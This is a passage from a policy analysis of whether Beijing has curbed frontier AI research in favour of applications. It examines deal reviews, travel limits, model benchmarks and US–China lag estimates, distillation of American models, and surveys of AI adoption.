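The Chinese government has gone further in controlling foreign ownership than foreign use. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. The Ministry of Commerce examined the deal, and the NDRC led a security review and ordered Meta to unwind the purchase in April 2026. Reuters' sources said that authorities had also investigated whether other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control laws. In early June the government issued broad rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology, data and national security.

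Under the October measures, a company must already register if a listed technology in China comes under foreign ownership or control, and it could need a licence under the final catalogue. ChinaTalk says this effectively codifies the Manus decision, since a company could not escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its headquarters. The measure concerns control of the technology, so it would not by itself stop a foreign fund from buying a small stake. The funding limits that officials discussed in the summer might prevent such a purchase, but only one of Reuters' sources mentioned them.

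The Manus case is also a poor example of Beijing favouring applications over frontier research, because officials blocked the deal even though Manus made a practical application. They appear to want to keep both application makers and frontier research companies under Chinese control.

The lack of a foreign buyer has not yet left the leading laboratories obviously short of money. DeepSeek and Moonshot both raised billions of dollars in 2026, with Chinese state funds among their investors. New laboratories are more vulnerable, because early investors usually get their money back when a company lists its shares or another company buys it. If no foreign company can buy a laboratory, early investors may expect a lower return and offer less money. Some founders may instead set up outside China and recruit Chinese researchers to join them there. The harm to frontier research in China might then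 take years to appear.

### Researchers' travel

The best-known reports of travel limits come from early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These reports describe instructions to particular people and companies, not a published ban, so it is hard to know how many people the limits affected or how long they lasted.

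Travel limits fit the same pattern as the export controls, because officials have reason to worry about disclosures only if the research is valuable. Researchers who stay in China can still train models, read foreign papers and attend some conferences by video. But they miss informal conversations about failed experiments and unpublished ideas, and they have fewer chances to work with foreign colleagues.

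Recruitment may suffer more than daily research. Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI before becoming Tencent's chief AI scientist, and Chinese laboratories benefit from hiring people with such experience. A researcher in California may be less willing to take a job in Beijing or Shenzhen if they could have to hand over their passport.

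## What Chinese laboratories have built and how widely AI is used

Chinese laboratories have released more models since AI Plus than before it, and the newer ones are larger and better. If China had successfully curbed frontier research, its laboratories should have produced fewer leading models, done smaller training runs, abandoned aims and fallen further behind the United States. Only the lag behind the United States gives any support to the claim that China curbed this research. On one consistent measure, the lag grew in the months after AI Plus to nearly eight months in March 2026, then shrank to between four and five months by July. The claim that applications have advanced rapidly is harder to confirm than many commentators suggest, because surveys give conflicting results on whether China uses AI more than the United States does.

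### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about a month after the full version of OpenAI's o1. Both are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) describes a series of Chinese open models after R1 that came close to the best American models on smaller budgets. In December 2025 DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale became the first open model to reach gold-medal scores on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Luong also argues that Chinese laboratories now help develop the methods behind frontier progress. For example, R1 popularised very large mixture-of-experts designs among open models.

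Chinese developers released models more often after AI Plus. Epoch AI's list of models scored on a common scale includes eight Chinese models released between January and mid-August 2025, from three developers, and more than 20 from the same months of 2026, from five. Some of the later models are small or cheap versions of a flagship, and Epoch AI may have tested Chinese models more thoroughly as they became better known. Even so, these counts give little sign that the field is shrinking.

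Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). A developer can choose tests that suit its model, but Kimi K3 also did well in outside rankings. It came third on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that it was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding leaderboard.

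These models also do more useful work than R1 did. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. But they may be less capable outside those tasks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* accepts the model's test scores as genuine but judges it likely to handle a narrower range of tasks well than its American rivals. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), its predecessor, GLM-5.2, won praise in Silicon Valley for matching the agentic abilities of Claude Opus 4.8. Yet GLM-5.2 scored almost six points lower than Opus 4.8 on Epoch AI's scale, and American developers took about five months to gain that many points.

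Stanford University's AI Index counted 35 notable Chinese models and 59 American ones in 2025, Mint reported, up from 15 and 40 in the previous edition's count for 2024. The Chinese total more than doubled in the year of AI Plus, while the American total rose by about half. Deciding which models are notable is partly a matter of judgement, and the count doesn't distinguish frontier models from clever small ones.

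### Training runs and spending

Chinese training runs have grown too, though they remain much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, took about 1.5 × 10^25. By October 2026, Epoch's estimate for the largest Chinese runs was about 2 × 10^25, a fivefold increase over R1 in less than two years. Most of that increase had happened by September 2025. Alibaba must have planned Qwen3-Max before the State Council published AI Plus, so the slower growth since then is more relevant to whether China has curbed frontier research.

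A curb would be expected to slow growth, but so would a shortage of chips. In Luong's comparison of the largest training runs of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, about 33 times as many as Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI labels the figures for both models speculative. It estimates that GPT-5 took about four times as many operations as Qwen3-Max, so the gap depends on which American model is used for comparison.

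Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Luong cites estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. A Bank of America estimate for China was far higher, at up to $98 billion, but still well below the American total. Chinese companies were already behind before AI Plus.

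Alibaba's plans do not suggest that it expects a limit. It plans models of 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, which would be roughly two to four times as large as Kimi K3 and at least five times as large as Qwen3-Max. Alibaba may fail to get the chips, but it would be unlikely to announce larger models if officials had privately told it to stop scaling up.

### What laboratory leaders want to build

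In September 2025, weeks after AI Plus, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told its annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Zhipu says one of its aims is "fully self-training" models. Tencent's Yao Shunyu has spoken publicly about recursive self-improvement, which would take AI research well beyond what factories or hospitals need today.

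Such statements help companies recruit researchers and attract investors, so they are weak evidence of how the companies spend their money. They are better evidence of official attitudes, because Alibaba paid a heavy fine during the last regulatory crackdown, and its chief executive would have good reason to keep quiet about superintelligence if he thought Beijing disapproved.

Other prominent figures in the industry, including Zhang Yaqin, put more weight on applications. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, urged developers to compete over applications instead of models. In January 2025, Kai-Fu Lee said that 01.AI, the start-up he founded, would leave training the largest models to bigger companies.

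01.AI did abandon frontier training, but its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, decided to do so because of cost, seven months before the AI Plus policy of August 2025. The company's last model on Epoch AI's list dates from March 2024 and was already far behind the best American systems at the time. The companies that could still afford frontier training after August 2025 mostly continued it.

### How to turn test scores into months

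Analysts convert test scores into a gap in months by comparing models' release dates. They either find when an American model first scored at least as high as a given Chinese model, or measure how long a Chinese model took to match a given American one.

The two methods can give very different lags for the same model. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 150.9 in April 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. The backward-looking lag was 4.6 months, the time since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. The forward-looking lag was eight months, the time between OpenAI's GPT-5 scoring 150.0 and GLM-5.1 becoming the first Chinese model to match it. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the best American score rises in jumps, and GLM-5.1 scored just above GPT-5 but well below Gemini 3 Pro.

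Neither method covers models that a laboratory hasn't released. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. It would add about two months to the estimated lead to account for this difference.

### The lag before and after August 2025

The table below applies the backward-looking method to Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. It covers R1 and each later Chinese model that beat the previous Chinese record by at least one point.

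| Chinese model | Release | Score | First American model to score as high | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | o1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
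| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

The average lag rose from about three months for the three models released before AI Plus to nearly six for the six released after it. This is the best statistical evidence for a curb, but it is weaker than it looks because R1 greatly lowers the earlier average. R1's lag is only a month because o1, released a month before it, was the first American model to score at least as high. But R1 scored three points below o1, and no Chinese model matched o1 until July 2025, seven months after o1's release.

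The forward-looking method shows no lasting increase in the gap. Chinese developers took about seven months to match o1, eight to match GPT-5, six to match Gemini 3 Pro and seven to match GPT-5.2 Pro. These times are close to the seven-month average since 2023 that Epoch AI gives on its page comparing the two countries. That page uses an earlier edition of the scores and gives a minimum gap of four months, so Epoch AI's own estimates of how close R1 came differ.

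The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores were exact, the lag would be about seven months at the lower end and three at the upper end. A change of a month or two between rows of the table may therefore be noise.

The best American model led the best Chinese one by just over five points at the end of August 2025. The lead grew to almost 11 points in late April 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and Kimi K3 cut it back to just over five.

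The gap closed again within a year. If AI Plus had moved resources away from the frontier, its effects should instead have accumulated as ministries and provinces carried it out. Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chips don't fit the timing well either. The gap had already reached 7.5 months with DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, before officials told companies not to buy the chips, and Kimi K3 came out before the first deliveries in August 2026. The restrictions may still have widened the gap in the spring.

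### Other estimates

Published estimates from 2026 range from parity to nine months, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Gap "effectively closed" (Stanford, relayed by Mint) | Performance of the two countries' models |
| 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year (Bloomberg Intelligence) | Scores on LiveBench, a set of tests |
| Four months (Mozilla) | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier |
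| Four to seven months (UK AI Security Institute) | Open-weight models and closed ones, on cyber tasks |
| Six to seven months (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 and closed models, on cyber tasks |
| About six and a half months (80,000 Hours) | The best models of each country, across dozens of tests |
| About eight months (US standards agency NIST) | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models |

The Bloomberg Intelligence figure, from October 2026, is the hardest to interpret. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the underlying scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. A gap of that size could mean DeepSeek is a short or a long time behind, depending on how fast scores on that test are rising. Only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

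Inc. Russia reports NIST's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026, and Epoch AI's scores agree well with this. But the estimate covers only one model. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro, and on Epoch AI's scores it was only five months behind, so judging China by V4 Pro alone would overstate its lag by three months.

The UK institute found that open-weight models' lag in cyber skills, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had since shortened. Barry also measured cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, but many readers took the results as a measure of general ability. Some Chinese developers now remove hacking abilities from their models before release, so cyber tests may increasingly reflect the developers' caution as well as their research.

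In autumn 2026, the closest to a consensus is that Chinese models lag by six to seven months in general ability. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months, and ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's lower estimate.

### How far behind China would be on its own

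The ChinaTalk article is about what Chinese laboratories would do if American ones slowed down. To answer this, the author estimates how much the Chinese laboratories gain from following, which he or she calls "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides close behind another to meet less wind. Drafting includes copying methods that others have shown to work, buying training materials that have become cheaper, distillation and theft. The author concludes that without it China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present lag.

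The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese ones rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, IFP expects that advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models, that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up about six and a half months. That leaves a lag of about six and a half months, close to the observed one.

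The estimate is less certain than the close match suggests. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling would be worth a little over three months. If the true ratio were 8 to 1, the expected lead would be under ten months, and following the leader, or "drafting", would need to account for only about three months of catching up. The ChinaTalk author accepts that evidence on distillation is scarce and suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than IFP's figure.

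Another possibility is that Chinese laboratories get more out of each chip, in which case part of the six and a half months would reflect their skill. The author finds this unconvincing, citing an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that laboratories with little computing power have no particular reason to find better methods sooner. American laboratories can run more experiments, and they also benefit from any technique DeepSeek publishes.

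Epoch AI has also looked at how quickly followers copy leading AI systems. Academics came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less computing power. Even so, Epoch AI thinks such copying is probably not enough to make up for a large gap in computing power.

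China's lag of six or seven months is shorter than its shortage of computing power would lead one to expect, so it can be explained without a curb on frontier research. If the lag were 20 months, the chip shortage would not account for all of it, and there would have to be another cause, perhaps official policy. A small curb could still have slowed Chinese laboratories without showing in these figures if drafting helps them more than IFP thinks.

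Chinese laboratories are short of people as well. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This talent drain began long before AI Plus, and researchers' own choices explain it better than any official decision to move them into applications.

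### Distillation and Beijing's part in it

Much distillation is ordinary practice. For example, companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes. The dispute is over Chinese developers who collect the outputs of American models against the owners' terms. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported finding this on their services.

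Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and focused on agentic coding. In September Anthropic described a campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, as one would expect if distillation had helped.

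Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories. Anthropic says they are close behind because of loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation, but it competes with them and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in that explanation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the February campaigns probably had very mixed effects and describes most distillation as benign, since developers often use another model just to clean up data they already have. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told the agency that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

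Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, carried by The Straits Times. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. This method appeals to teams short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can train on it many times.

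Beijing also encourages distillation for industrial use. Its "AI + Manufacturing" policy of January 2026 supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models for factories. The government documents contain no instruction to distil American models. The purpose is to get small, cheap models into factories, and a factory inspection model that runs on one server takes almost no resources from a frontier laboratory. The policy therefore emphasises applications, although distillation also helps frontier developers.

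Chinese officials could have slowed frontier research by banning developers from collecting the outputs of American models for distillation. US officials complained about the practice at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. Their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Some developers have since asked the industry ministry what is allowed, so they evidently think officials might set limits.

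The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. If they are right, official tolerance of distillation could eventually harm Chinese frontier research, even if it improves Chinese models' test scores in the short run.

### What a wider lag in late 2026 could mean

On 27 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimated that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, compared with three to six months in September, if defences against distillation hold and chips stay scarce. The article supports this with the current Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

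Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that penalises invented facts. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. In January 2026 the much older Kimi K2.5 also scored 47, which at the time put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Part of the 18-point gap in November therefore comes from the change in method, though the added tests may well have exposed an existing weakness.

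The lag has probably grown, because Anthropic and others released stronger models in the autumn while GLM-5.5 was delayed and Moonshot faced losing its rented chips. American companies had also become better at hiding their models' reasoning. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that its new defences had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. Distillers may get round these defences, for instance by using resellers or training on the visible steps a coding agent takes, which are harder to hide than its reasoning.

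By IFP's reasoning, the American rule on overseas data centres would raise the American advantage in computing power from 16 to 1 to about 21 to 1, which would lengthen China's expected lag by little more than a month. That is an average, and a laboratory that trains almost entirely abroad could be delayed much longer.

A wider lag therefore doesn't by itself show that Beijing has curbed frontier research. American defences, chip rules, faster American progress and a change in the tests could also explain it. The October 2026 guidelines on blind investment came in the same weeks, but a training run takes months, so any effect on models is unlikely to have appeared by November.

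Comparing individual laboratories would reveal more than the national figure does. If laboratories that rent chips abroad fall behind while those with chips at home keep up, the American rule is the likely cause. A slowdown at laboratories that have enough chips and rely little on distillation would be much harder to explain without a decision by Beijing or the companies themselves. The comparison would need to include closed models, because Alibaba now withholds the weights of its best models.

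### Whether applications have advanced

The claim that China chose applications over the frontier implies that it should be good at applications by now. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares three surveys that point in different directions:

| Survey | Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
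| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use reported by respondents | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The first survey counts an organisation as a user even if only one department has tried a chatbot, and it puts the United States slightly ahead in fully implementing the technology. Microsoft counts individuals, so a country with many farmers and older factory workers scores lower. By that measure, the United States has a higher share of users, but China's larger population gives it more in total, with about 150 million working-age users against 58 million in the United States.

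None of these surveys can show whether AI Plus worked, because two came before it and Microsoft published its figures only three months after it. But they cast doubt on the common assumption that China already had a clear lead in everyday use when Schmidt and others praised its approach in August 2025.

Factory robots are the strongest evidence for a Chinese lead. China had about 2 million in operation in 2024, more than five times the American total. But many factory robots repeat a fixed movement and use little AI, and China also has a much larger manufacturing industry than the United States. CSIS sees a weakness in cloud computing, which relatively few Chinese companies use. Manufacturers without it have more trouble installing and updating AI tools across their sites.

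In an April 2026 working paper, *China's Diffusion-Forward AI Strategy*, Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard make the fullest academic case that China puts applications first. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, they describe an "investor-state" that buys shares in companies through more than 2,000 government funds and treats AI as an input to production. By early 2026 the CAC had recorded over 1,177 registrations of generative AI services, nearly a quarter of them from organisations linked to the state. The registration count is higher than the 796 services the CAC had fully approved by the end of February, presumably because it includes products built on other companies' models.

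Chen and Rithmire's main example is UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen. The city government of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan to bring it into the local car industry's supply chain, and UBTECH's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 humanoid robot in June 2025 and its thousandth in December. This shows that a city can help a company make robots quickly, but not how much work the robots do or whether car makers would buy them without public support. Chen and Rithmire also point out that AI use remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, and that overinvestment has strained public finances.

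Their account doesn't describe a curb on frontier research either. According to the HBS summary, progress in models still matters under the strategy. The city that funded UBTECH would probably not have funded a language model instead.

Chinese companies have also struggled to earn money from applications. Bloomberg Intelligence says the industry may stay unprofitable until 2030 because more than 1,100 language models compete on price. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours, while ChatGPT has more than twice that number each week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

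Luong expects the benefits to come later, through data. Robots and factories that use AI produce records of physical work that American laboratories can't easily obtain, and developers can use these records to improve the next models. If so, wider use of AI would eventually help frontier research. Qian doubts that this advantage exists yet. Raw data is of limited use in post-training, where laboratories increasingly make their gains, and China's industry for turning it into specialised training material is at a very early stage. The data's value may also depend on what the next models are for, since factory video would help far more with building robots than with building coding models.
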